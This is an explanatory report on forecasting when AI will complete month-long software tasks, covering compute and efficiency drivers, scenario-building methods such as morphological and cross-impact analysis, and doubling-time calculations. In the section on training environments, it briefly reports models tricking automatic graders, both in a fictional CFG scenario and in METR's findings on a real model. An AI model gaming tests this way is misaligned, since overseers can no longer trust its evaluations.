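To learn long tasks, a model needs environments as well as text. Environments are simulated workplaces where the model can attempt a job and have software or a person grade the result. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Nobody outside the companies publishes the number of environments or the length of their tasks.

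Spending on environments is a weak substitute for such a count, because an expensive environment can still be bad. In the fictional "Plateau" scenario of CFG's *The future of AI*, models learn to trick the automatic graders instead of mastering the tasks, and skills learned in one environment don't carry over to others. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that real models do exploit flawed tests. Month-long tasks are also slow to write and grade, both for evaluators and for companies that want to train on them, although the companies have far more money.

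Most efficiency estimates already include the effect of general improvements in data, since a model trained on cleaner text needs less compute to reach the same score. The running example therefore needs a separate data driver only for the supply of environments with very long tasks.

### AI's share of AI research

If AI systems do more of the research, efficiency could improve faster, and every later milestone would come sooner. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. But it publishes only the totals, as Tadepalli notes, so he estimated the automated share from the time horizon instead.

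He assumed that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that tasks become rarer with length according to a power law. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before, with a range of 30% to 73% depending on the power law. The sharp cut-off is hard to accept because OpenAI's agents often failed at research tasks far shorter than the best models' reported horizon.

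The share of work that AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did 90% of the tasks instantly and everyone still had to wait for the other 10%, the gain would depend on how long that 10% took. The speed-up itself is more useful to a forecaster. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is the best available figure, but it covers one company and required inside access.

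### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can track chip sales, chip prices and data centre construction fairly well, and listed companies report their capital spending every quarter. Only the laboratories know how much compute their newest models used, how much of it went into the later stages of training, what their training environments contain and how much of their research is done by AI. Outsiders infer algorithmic efficiency from public models, and the laboratories could probably produce much better estimates from their own records.

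Developers are disclosing less about the models that matter most for forecasting. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model itself private. Training compute figures were missing for 19 of the closed models, including all those from 2026. All 35 open models had compute figures, but METR's time horizons were available only for 26 of the closed models.

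Only seven systems had both a compute figure and a time horizon. Any formula that converts one into the other is therefore based on very few of the models it is supposed to describe, and those come from a few developers over a short period. Costa's sample is incomplete, and a different selection might find a few more. But the figures are not missing at random, because companies choose what to disclose. A forecaster who fills the gaps with the old trend is assuming that the trend still holds.

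### Counting twice and assuming the answer

The easiest mistake is to count one driver twice. Spending pays for training compute, so treating them as separate drivers and putting both on their high paths counts the same money twice. AI's help with research can also be counted twice. If efficiency now grows 6x a year with AI already doing part of the work, the 6x includes that help, and only an increase in AI's help should raise the forecast.

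A capability score is also a poor choice of driver, because it measures an output rather than a cause. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. But both measure what models can do, and both would probably flatten if compute growth stopped. The score can help to estimate a horizon that METR hasn't measured, but it can't be used to explain why the horizon would grow faster in one scenario than in another.

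The most serious mistake is to use capability itself as an axis, because capability is what the forecast is meant to predict. CFG sorts its five scenarios by whether one actor or several control development, and by whether automated research brings rapid growth toward fully autonomous agents or progress levels off. This suits CFG's purpose, which was to test policies. But a forecaster who used the same axes could not present the early arrival of autonomous agents in the fast scenarios as a finding, since those scenarios are defined by rapid progress toward such agents.

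One way to check a driver is to ask whether someone who doesn't know when the milestone arrives could verify the driver's value. They could verify "training compute grows 2.5x a year" but not "AI becomes capable quickly," because verifying the second claim requires looking at the milestones.

AI's contribution to research is an awkward driver to specify because AI capability feeds back into research progress. Assuming that AI triples the speed of research by 2028 comes close to assuming that AI can do long research tasks by then. It is better to specify how much faster progress becomes with each doubling of the time horizon. METR credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, which makes AI's part roughly a 1.8x speed-up. If all of that came during the four or so doublings between GPT-5's horizon of just over two hours and the reported horizon of a week, each doubling made progress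 about 15% faster. This figure is high, since some of the speed-up probably came earlier and other companies may have gained less.

### Drivers for the running example

Four drivers are enough for the running example, and each needs a low, a middle and a high path. When Epoch AI projected the number of large AI models, it similarly set conservative and aggressive values around a median for inputs such as investment in the largest training run.

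On the low path, leading developers' training compute grows only as fast as chip production. On the middle path, training times stop getting longer, so training compute grows about 3.5x a year, close to the 3.4x that the AI Futures Project forecast for the leading company in its *AI 2027* scenario. On the high path, training compute follows the current trend until it nears 10²⁹ FLOP in 2028.

The paths start with efficiency growing 6x a year. On the low path, that growth would fall to a little under 3x a year if it slowed in step with compute. The high path adds one more advance on the scale of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that those models brought a gain of roughly 10x on some benchmarks. Another such gain, spread over four years, would raise annual growth from 6x to a little over 10x.

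| Driver | Current value | Low path | Middle path | High path | Source | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5x a year (4–6x) | 2.5x a year | 3.5x a year | 5x a year to 2028, then 2.5x | Epoch AI | Every quarter |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 6x a year (1–50x) | 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year | Ho and colleagues | Every year |
| Long-task environments | No public count; spending in the billions | Few, and easy to cheat | Enough for week-long tasks | Enough for month-long tasks | Epoch AI and company statements | Every six months |
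| AI's help with research | About a twofold speed-up at Anthropic (1.3–3x) | No further gain | Progress 5% faster with each doubling of the horizon | 15% faster with each doubling | METR | Every six months |

The middle path for AI's help is a judgement, and the row for environments has no numbers because nobody publishes any. The table omits spending, chip sales and power because including them would count compute twice. The forecaster should still check them every quarter, since they can show a change in training compute long before anyone estimates the size of the next model.

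## Combining drivers into a small set of scenarios

Four drivers with three paths each can combine in 81 ways. That is too many scenarios to read or plan for, so forecasters need a way to reduce them to a handful. The two-axis matrix is the quickest method. Morphological analysis can handle more drivers, and cross-impact analysis also estimates how the drivers affect one another, but both take much more work.

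### The two-axis matrix

A group forecasting when machines will be able to do month-long software tasks could draw a matrix with the growth of training compute on one axis, from 2.5x to 5x a year, and the growth of algorithmic efficiency on the other, from 3x to 10x a year. Multiplying the two gives the growth of effective compute, which is 7.5x a year if both are low, 15x if only training compute growth is high, 25x if only efficiency growth is high, and 50x if both are high.

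Building a grid of four futures from two drivers takes little time once the group has ranked its uncertainties, and the grid is easy to explain to a minister. But the group has to leave out every other driver. Here it would drop the supply of training environments for long tasks and AI's help with AI research, although either could change the date. If developers had plenty of compute but few good environments, the milestone might come late even in the quadrant where both chosen drivers favor fast progress. Whoever writes that quadrant's narrative has to make assumptions about the omitted drivers and may not state them.

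A group that would otherwise drop a driver can try merging it with another under a label like "technical progress", but this works only if the two drivers rise and fall together.

The two axes themselves should not rise and fall together. Suppose training compute and efficiency each have an even chance of being high. If they are independent, each quadrant has a 25% chance. But suppose efficiency has a 70% chance of being high when compute is high, and only a 30% chance when compute is low. The quadrants are then far from equal:

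| Training compute | Efficiency | Chance if independent | Chance if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 25% | 35% |
| High | Low | 25% | 15% |
| Low | High | 25% | 15% |
| Low | Low | 25% | 35% |

The correlation between the two drivers raises the chance that both land at the same end from 50% to 70%. The quadrants where both are high or both are low have the earliest and latest dates, so a forecaster who ignores the correlation will make the range of dates too narrow. Some correlation is likely, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

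Capability and adoption are another risky pair of axes. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) generally assumes that more capable AI will be used more, because reliable systems have more applications and people trust them more. A forecaster should therefore give a low probability to the quadrant in which very capable systems are little used. The office accepts that this could happen, for example if laws or limited access held adoption back, and a planner might well want to study it.

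Before choosing two axes, the group can ask whether learning the value of one would change its estimate of the other. If so, it should replace one axis or stop treating the quadrants as equally likely.

### Morphological analysis

In morphological analysis, a group lists the possible states of each driver and forms every combination of one state per driver. It then checks whether each pair of states could occur in the same future, and deletes every combination that contains a pair that could not. Finally, it sorts the remaining combinations into a few scenarios.

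Judging conditions in pairs takes far less time than judging every full combination. Kilian and colleagues used 14 dimensions, each with three or four possible conditions, which gives 15,116,544 combinations but only 981 pairs of conditions from different dimensions. At two minutes a pair, a group could judge all the pairs in most of a working week.

But a pairwise check can miss a contradiction among three states when any two of them are compatible. It also removes nothing when no states contradict each other, as is the case in all 81 combinations of the running example. Fast growth in compute with slow growth in efficiency, for example, may be unlikely, but it is possible.

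After removing contradictory combinations, the group may then want to delete others that seem unlikely or dull. This is acceptable if it records its reasons, because a judgement about likelihood, unlike a contradiction, is open to disagreement.

Kilian and colleagues instead averaged experts' ratings of the two conditions in each pair and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four futures. Human-level general AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive, moderately fast transition had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. That figure can't be the probability of both conditions occurring, because it is higher than the likelihood of human-level general AI alone. Similarly, the ratings for when advanced AI would arrive add up to 151%, with 42% for under 20 years, 66% for 20 to 40 years and 43% for over 40 years. The researchers had asked people to judge each condition separately and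 weren't trying to predict a path, so the ratings are usable as rankings but not for forecasting a date.

### The UK government's scenarios

In 2023, the Government Office for Science worked with more than 70 experts to develop its first set of AI scenarios, combining morphological analysis with workshops. It chose five critical uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, for a total of 32 combinations. The office tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

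The consistency test removed 19 combinations. The vote removed eight more that had passed the test, because other combinations made a more useful set. A forecaster therefore can't infer how likely those eight were from their exclusion.

For the edition of June 2026, the office separated job losses from adoption, which gave it six uncertainties, and scored each on a five-point scale. Six such scales allow 15,625 combinations, so the office relied on research and expert judgement to choose five again. It grouped them by how fast AI progresses:

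| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continued | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Accelerated | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same level of capability, but they differ greatly for an official who works on security or trade. In Open Frontier, freely available models have nearly caught up with the best private ones, and criminals use them widely. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also match each other in capability. The five scenarios therefore amount to three for someone who wants a date for an autonomy milestone.

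### From 512 combinations to five scenarios at CFG

CFG followed a similar procedure with its nine parameters. It treated each as a yes-or-no question about whether something had happened, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. It then looked at pairs and triplets of parameters and published four exclusions.

| Combination that CFG removed | Its reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI R&D, and no method for aligning very capable AI with its developer's goals | Alignment matters less if AI stays less capable |
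| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, without a multilateral safety agreement | Both can't be true while companies lead development |
| Powerful open-weight models, and inadequate guardrails against misuse | Cases with misuse matter more to policymakers |
| An escalating US-China rivalry without automated AI R&D | Governments would not make AI a security priority without rapid gains |

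No rule links parameters from different groups, so the total number of remaining combinations is the product of the number remaining in each group. Five of the eight combinations of automated R&D, alignment and rivalry remain. Seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the US lead and the safety agreement remain, as do three of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails. No rule involves economically useful agents, so they can be either present or absent. The total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2, or 210.

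The third rule doesn't match its explanation. CFG writes that it left out open-weight models without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy. CFG defines inadequate guardrails as those that fail to prevent large-scale misuse, so the printed rule removes the futures CFG wanted to keep. This is probably a slip. Correcting it would still leave 210 combinations, but the 70 with powerful open-weight models would be different.

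The rule about the front-runner has a similar flaw. CFG's list of parameters defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but its explanation of the rule describes a lead of at least a year. The combination is contradictory only under the first definition, because an American company can't be a year ahead of everybody and less than a year ahead of China. CFG allows the combination if there is a multilateral agreement, presumably because the front-runner could then be an international consortium. The rule involves three parameters, so checking pairs alone would not have produced it.

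In 84 of the 210 surviving combinations, AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research threefold but can't reliably do five-step tasks from ordinary office jobs. AI skills are uneven enough that this isn't impossible, but it is hard to believe. Removing these cases would leave 126 combinations, and CFG may well have done so later without publishing another rule.

A forecaster should also question the exclusion of scenarios with a US-China rivalry but no automated research. CFG defines the rivalry partly by large government projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion. Both governments could spend that much trying to automate research, well before anyone succeeds, and the spending might make automation happen sooner.

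CFG reduced the 210 combinations to about ten narratives by identifying the broad futures it considered essential and merging variants that differed in one parameter if the difference didn't change the lessons for policymakers. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry then commented on the drafts. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some experts expected a long standoff, so it wrote both endings. It published five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

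These steps depend on judgement, and another team starting with the same 210 combinations could easily have published a different set of five. CFG acknowledges this, describing its method as a transparent record rather than a replicable procedure.

### Cross-impact analysis

Morphological analysis only shows whether two states can occur together, while cross-impact analysis is used to estimate how much one changes the probability of the other. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 and first used it in a card game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum company gave away for its centenary. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to determine whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed.

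Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, explains how analysts do this without the cards:

1. They choose the events, usually between 10 and 40 of them.
2. Experts estimate the probability of each event by a given year.
3. Experts estimate how the probability of each event would change if each of the others occurred.
4. The analysts check that the estimates are consistent.
5. A computer simulates the events many times and counts how often each one occurs.

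The third step is laborious because $n$ events require estimates of $n^2 - n$ conditional probabilities, which is 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty.

For the check, analysts use a basic rule of probability. If $A$ and $B$ are two events, then

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$$

where $P(A \mid B)$ is the probability of $A$ given that $B$ occurs. The overall probability of $A$ has to be the weighted average of its probabilities with and without $B$.

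Let $B$ be fast growth in training compute and $A$ fast growth in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose an expert gives $B$ a 50% chance. She thinks $A$ has a 70% chance if $B$ happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and when somebody asks about $A$ by itself, she says 60%. All four numbers sound reasonable, but the rule gives

$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

and not 0.6. She could lower her overall estimate of $A$ to 50%. She could also keep it at 60% and decide that efficiency has a 50% chance, not 30%, of growing fast when compute growth is slow. In that case the two drivers depend on each other much less than she first thought. The arithmetic can show that her estimates conflict, but only she can decide which one to change. Gordon considers what people learn from resolving such conflicts one of the main benefits of the method.

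The rule also limits each estimate. In Gordon's example, one event has a 50% chance and another a 60% chance. Out of 100 futures, the first occurs in 50 and the second in 60, so both occur in at least 10 and at most 50. The probability of the first event given the second must therefore lie between 0.17 (10/60) and 0.83 (50/60).

Estimates can stay within these limits and still contradict each other. In a sample matrix from Gordon, event 1 has a probability of 0.25 and event 2 has a probability of 0.40. Event 2 has a probability of 0.50 if event 1 occurs, so the two should happen together 0.25 × 0.50, or 12.5%, of the time. But event 1 has a probability of 0.60 if event 2 occurs, which gives 0.40 × 0.60, or 24%. These results can't both be right if the numbers are ordinary conditional probabilities. The estimates could be compatible if each number described the effect of one event happening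 first or, as Gordon allows, if the experts had estimated the initial probabilities as though no other event would occur. Analysts have to tell the experts which kind of estimate they want, because the consistency rule applies only to probabilities that already take the other events into account.

In the simulation, the computer picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the others. It repeats this until it has decided every event, then starts a new run. The share of runs in which an event occurs becomes its new probability. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, had misgivings about the practice of the time and calculated bounds on the probability of several events occurring together. They suggested that these bounds could replace the simulation.

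*Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* (2011) compared a simulation with a method based on difference equations and found that the ranking of events by expected impact could depend on which method analysts used. A ranking produced with only one method may therefore be an artifact of that method.

*A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) presents a newer version that comes closer to what a forecaster of dates needs. It replaces yes-or-no events with factors that can have several outcomes. Experts estimate how many times more likely one outcome becomes if another occurs. The method then calculates a probability for every combination, even if some estimates are inconsistent. Eleven factors with three outcomes each have 177,147 combinations, too many to estimate directly. Roponen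 and Salo tested the method on how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces.

The outcomes of each factor in this method don't overlap and together cover every possibility. One factor can be a date, divided into periods such as "before 2028", "2028 to 2030" and "after 2030 or never". The method can therefore technically be used for timelines, but the dates would still come from experts' guesses about how the factors interact, and those guesses can be consistent but wrong.

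### Variety, interest and likelihood

Forecasters who want dates need scenario weights, meaning a probability for each scenario. Many scenario planners would object. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Millett (2014) recalls that the first generation of planners, at Shell, the research institute SRI International and the consultancy GBN, insisted that nobody should ever assign probabilities to scenarios. He adds that very few analysts did so, and wonders whom the planners were arguing with. Neither CFG nor the Government Office for Science gives likelihoods for its scenarios.

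Choosing scenarios for variety makes sense in policy work, because a varied set exposes more weaknesses in a plan than several versions of the likeliest future. But a group that does this can leave out the most probable futures. Suppose slow progress has a 20% chance, fast progress 15% and something in between 65%, and a group writes only the slow and fast scenarios because they make a better workshop. Someone who later divides all the probability between those two, in proportion, will raise the chance of fast progress from 15% to 43%.

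CFG's five scenarios have a gap of this kind, because none has training compute continuing to grow at 5x a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020. In CFG's compute curves, growth in the largest training runs starts at rates from 2.5x a year in Plateau to 3.5x in Take-off, and the rates decline over time. A forecaster who treated the five scenarios as complete would give continued 5x growth no weight.

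The Government Office for Science's scenarios don't include a future in which progress stops now, because even the lowest score on its capability scale means AI that is substantially better than today's.

Overlapping scenarios cause different errors. The UK scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the office expects the real future to contain elements of all of them. Suppose a forecaster gave a 30% chance each to the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. A future with an economic boom and large job losses could fit either, so readers couldn't tell whether the chance of at least one occurring was 60% or lower. In its 2008 companion to the CIA primer, the US Defense Intelligence Agency therefore tells analysts to assign probabilities only to a complete set of alternatives that do not overlap.

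A set that meets this condition can be rather dull. It has to cover the unremarkable outcomes in the middle of the range, and its outer scenarios have to be open-ended so that they include extreme cases nobody has thought of.

### Three scenarios for the running example

In a forecast of when machines will complete month-long software tasks, the easiest way to get scenarios that cover every possibility without overlapping is to divide one measurable quantity into bands. The growth rate of effective compute is a good candidate because effective compute combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Scenarios based on the task horizon's doubling time would be simpler, but they couldn't explain why the horizon grows at that rate.

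Multiplying the paths for compute and efficiency gives nine growth rates:

| Training compute | Efficiency 3x a year | Efficiency 6x a year | Efficiency 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 7.5x (slow) | 15x (trend) | 25x (trend) |
| 3.5x a year | 10.5x (slow) | 21x (trend) | 35x (fast) |
| 5x a year | 15x (trend) | 30x (trend) | 50x (fast) |

The boundaries are 12x and 32x. On a logarithmic scale, 12x is roughly halfway between the combination in which both drivers are low and the one in which both are in the middle, and 32x is roughly halfway between the middle combination and the one in which both are high. The current rate, about 30x, is near the top of the trend band.

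A forecaster should classify the outcome by average growth during 2027, so that in 2028 she can tell which scenario the world is in. She also has to choose a method of measuring efficiency beforehand, because existing estimates range from 3x to 60x a year. Switching methods could move the outcome from the slow scenario to the fast one without any change in AI. The natural choice is Ho and colleagues' method, which produced the 6x figure.

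The slow scenario covers all growth below 12x. Typically, all four drivers are on their low paths. When compute grows only as fast as chip production, developers have less of it for experiments, so efficiency also improves more slowly. A war over Taiwan or a treaty capping model size would probably also keep growth below 12x, as would a complete halt.

The trend scenario runs from 12x to 32x. In a typical case, the drivers follow their middle paths, and models learn to do week-long tasks but have few good environments for training on month-long ones.

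The fast scenario covers every outcome above 32x. In a typical case, the drivers follow their high paths, which include another advance as large as the first reasoning models. Any larger breakthrough also falls in this scenario.

Only the growth of effective compute defines the scenarios, so the individual drivers could differ from the typical case. Outsiders can't measure environments or AI's help well enough to use either as a boundary. Any extra help from AI will also start to affect measured efficiency, though one year is short enough to keep that overlap small. Each scenario needs a range of dates because compute could grow fast while good environments remained scarce.

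The forecaster has to decide how closely compute and efficiency move together, though she doesn't need a full cross-impact analysis for this set. If each driver's three paths were equally likely and the drivers were independent, the slow and fast scenarios would each have a 22% chance. If the drivers always took matching paths instead, each scenario would have a 33% chance.

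## Turning scenarios into dates

The slow, trend and fast scenarios differ in how quickly effective compute grows. To assign them dates, a forecaster needs to know the length of tasks AI systems can complete today and how fast that length is growing.

### The basic calculation

If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the milestone arrives at

$$\text{date} = \text{start} + D \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current value}}\right)$$

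where $D$ is the doubling time and "start" is the date of the current value. The logarithm counts the doublings still to come.

In the running example, the target is 167 hours at 80% reliability. The current value is 3 hours 6 minutes, the 80% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its tracker in May 2026. The target is about 54 times that, or 5.75 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 23 months, so the milestone arrives in April 2028.

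A modest error in the current value has little effect on the date. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the starting value of 3 hours 6 minutes were 20% too high, the true date would be five or six weeks later. But the measurements can be much further off. The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at the same pace.

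The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November should supply a better starting value. Press reports of it put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, probably at 50% success. The 50% horizon was nearly 11 times the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 and at least five times for Mythos Preview, so Astra's 80% horizon was perhaps 4 to 8 hours when OpenAI released it in September. Doubling Mythos Preview's 80% horizon every four months gives 6 hours for September, so the older starting value still looks usable, though a serious forecast should use METR's own new 80% figure instead.

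### Which doubling time to use

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster doubling time at four months. In January 2026, after re-estimating 14 models on its larger set of tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A forum post about that update, *METR Time Horizons*, describes recent growth as about 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal cites the same 3.6-month figure from the November results.

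| Doubling time | Basis | Month-long tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months | Press report of METR's November update | January 2028 |
| 4 months | METR, possible pace in 2024 | April 2028 |
| 7 months | METR, 2019 to early 2025 | September 2029 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by almost two years.

The 89-day figure is probably a little too short. METR published it before correcting the statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent horizons more than early ones, which flattens the trend. For example, if the horizon had doubled every four months for two years and METR then cut only the last value by 20%, the doubling time would rise to 4.2 months. The seven-month figure is probably too long because it gives a lot of weight to years when progress was slower. Four months is a reasonable middle value.

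METR fitted these trends wholly or partly to 50% horizons, while the milestone requires 80%. METR considers the two trends very similar. As a rough check, one can compare Mythos Preview's 80% horizon with those of three earlier models, using the dates on which METR added each of them to its tracker:

| Earlier model | Its 80% horizon | Doubling time from then to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 20 minutes | 4.0 months |
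| GPT-5, August 2025 | 25 minutes | 3.1 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 27 minutes | 1.7 months |

The comparison is rough because the earlier values come from METR's original set of tasks. Over the longest period, it agrees with the four-month figure. It also shows how far off a forecast could be if it started from the most recent model.

*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect slower growth. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its graded results. Companies could raise spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but once it becomes a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The post forecasts this slowdown for 2026 or 2027. If the 3.6-month figure is right, the slowdown had not begun by November 2026, but it could still come before the milestone.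 The basic formula cannot represent it.

### When the pace changes

To let the pace change, suppose that each doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

$$D\,\frac{r^n - 1}{r - 1}$$

If $D$ is four months and 5.75 doublings remain, the milestone arrives in about June 2029 if progress slows with an $r$ of 1.2, or in about November 2027 if it speeds up with an $r$ of 0.9. The first doubling takes four months in both cases, so the two futures would look the same at the start.

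If $r$ is below 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, $D/(1-r)$. For an $r$ of 0.9, that time is 40 months, and the 80% horizon would reach 1.6 working years in July 2028, reach about 1,600 working years in April 2029, and become infinite in September 2029.

The formula must therefore stop being true before then. By the twentieth doubling, the horizon would be doubling in 16 days, while companies need months to train a new model. An infinite horizon could still make sense, though. A system that can plan, check its work and recover from mistakes might manage a ten-year project about as reliably as a one-year project, and task length would then stop being a useful measure of difficulty. But the formula is no evidence for an infinite horizon, because anyone who sets $r$ below 1 has already assumed one. It's safer to use such values only for short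 extrapolations. Over the 5.75 doublings in the example, an $r$ of 0.9 never requires a doubling in less than two months.

The evidence on $r$ is thin. METR fitted several curves to data on models released between 2019 and March 2025. Steady exponential growth ($r = 1$) fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a simple hyperbola has $r = 0.5$). METR also rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because METR had seen no sign of slowing and because tiny differences in the data would put the ceiling in very different places. But those data end before most of the recent growth.

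AI's help with research could plausibly bring $r$ below 1, since each model could then arrive sooner than the last, as Rodriguez explains. The *AI 2027* scenario has an accelerating curve of this kind, with the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. That year, a reader commenting on tdo's posts thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the curve. The reader was right about 2025, but by May 2026 METR's tracker had a model at over three hours. A few months of slow or fast progress are weak evidence about $r$.

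### From compute to pace

To base each scenario's $D$ and $r$ on the work on drivers rather than pick them by feel, a forecaster needs a rule that converts growth in compute into growth in the time horizon.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose model makes better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments, supply the simplest rule. In their model, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute:

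$$D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\ln c_{\text{old}}}{\ln c_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $c$ is the yearly growth factor of training compute. If it fell from 5x to 2.5x, a four-month doubling time would become seven months. When they applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute, month-long tasks at 80% reliability, the milestone in the running example, arrived seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay would be shorter if they repeated the calculation today, because a slowdown would stretch fewer doublings. More than eight remained in 2025, when the best 80% horizons were around half an hour, and fewer than six remain now.

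METR's study of Anthropic is evidence against the idea that the horizon can grow only in proportion to compute. According to Rodriguez, METR concluded that extra compute did not explain why Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

CFG's scenarios show other ways the conversion to dates can go wrong. CFG started from a training run of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2024 and gave each scenario its own growth factor. It then reduced growth each year to allow for limits on power, chips and data, and for signal delays between chips.

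| CFG scenario | Initial growth in the largest training run | Yearly multiplier on that growth |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5x | 0.7 |
| Big AI | 3x | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25x | 0.85 |
| Arms Race | 3.25x | 0.875 |
| Take-off | 3.5x | 0.9 |

CFG adjusted some of these curves for events in the stories. In Diplomacy, for example, a major AI incident in 2028 slows training, and an invasion of Taiwan slows it in one ending of Arms Race.

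If the multiplier applies to the whole growth factor, then by 2027, the third year, the largest training run grows 1.2x in Plateau and 2.8x in Take-off. Under the proportional rule, these figures give doubling times of 32 months and 6 months. So even in Take-off, where AI advances rapidly toward superintelligence, the horizon would grow more slowly than it does now. The conversion is at fault, as CFG warns that capability and compute are not directly correlated in its scenarios because algorithms, data and developers' aims also differ. Its curves are useful as cautious paths for compute, but estimating dates from them requires a second driver besides compute.

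The running example therefore uses effective compute, which includes algorithmic efficiency, and uses $r$ to account for AI's help with research. It assumes that the four-month doubling time reflects the current 30x yearly growth in effective compute. If yearly growth changes to a factor of $g$, the doubling time becomes $4 \times \ln 30 / \ln g$ months. On the middle path for AI's help, progress speeds up by 5% with each doubling, so $r$ is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. On the high path, progress speeds up by 15% with each doubling, so $r$ is about 0.87.

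The scenarios separate in January 2027. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months until then, it will be about 12 hours and will need 3.8 more doublings to reach the target.

| Scenario | Growth in effective compute | First doubling from January 2027 | $r$ | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7.5x | 6.8 months | 1 | February 2029 |
| Trend | 21x | 4.5 months | 0.95 | April 2028 |
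| Fast | 50x | 3.5 months | 0.87 | December 2027 |

This table omits the supply of training environments for long tasks because nobody has measured it. A group that expects a shortage can raise $r$. In the slow scenario, an $r$ of 1.2 would move the central date to October 2029.

### The dispute over probabilities

Three dates become a forecast only when somebody says how likely each scenario is, and many scenario writers, such as the UK's Government Office for Science, decline to. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it. Sarma and colleagues advise planners not to debate precise probabilities, and they compare AI with a crisis over Taiwan, which governments have to plan for even if they think it unlikely. They add that an official can learn little from a forecast of 20% about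 whether her actions would change the figure.

Forecasters reply that nobody can use or score a date without a probability. Suppose a ministry could spend £10 million now to prevent £50 million of disruption that will occur if the milestone arrives by the end of 2028. The spending is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 20%. Telling the ministry that the milestone "could" arrive by then doesn't help it decide, because that would be true at 2% and at 90%.

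The same vagueness makes a forecast impossible to check, because saying that a milestone "could" arrive gives no probability to score. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 75% scores 0.06 if the milestone arrives in time and 0.56 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

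For a question about dates, the forecasters are right to assign probabilities to scenarios. The comparison with defence planning is weaker than it looks, because defence planners also judge likelihood. No government can prepare for everything, so when planners include a war over Taiwan and leave out other wars, they are judging likelihood without writing the judgement down. Scenario writers still have good reason to worry that readers will mistake a guess of 0.25 for a measurement.

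Sarma and colleagues also recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under different levels of investment. The central dates above are already conditional, since each is when the milestone would arrive if effective compute grew at a given rate. Conditional dates ease much of the dispute, because a reader who distrusts the weights can keep the dates and substitute her own weights.

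### Weighting the scenarios

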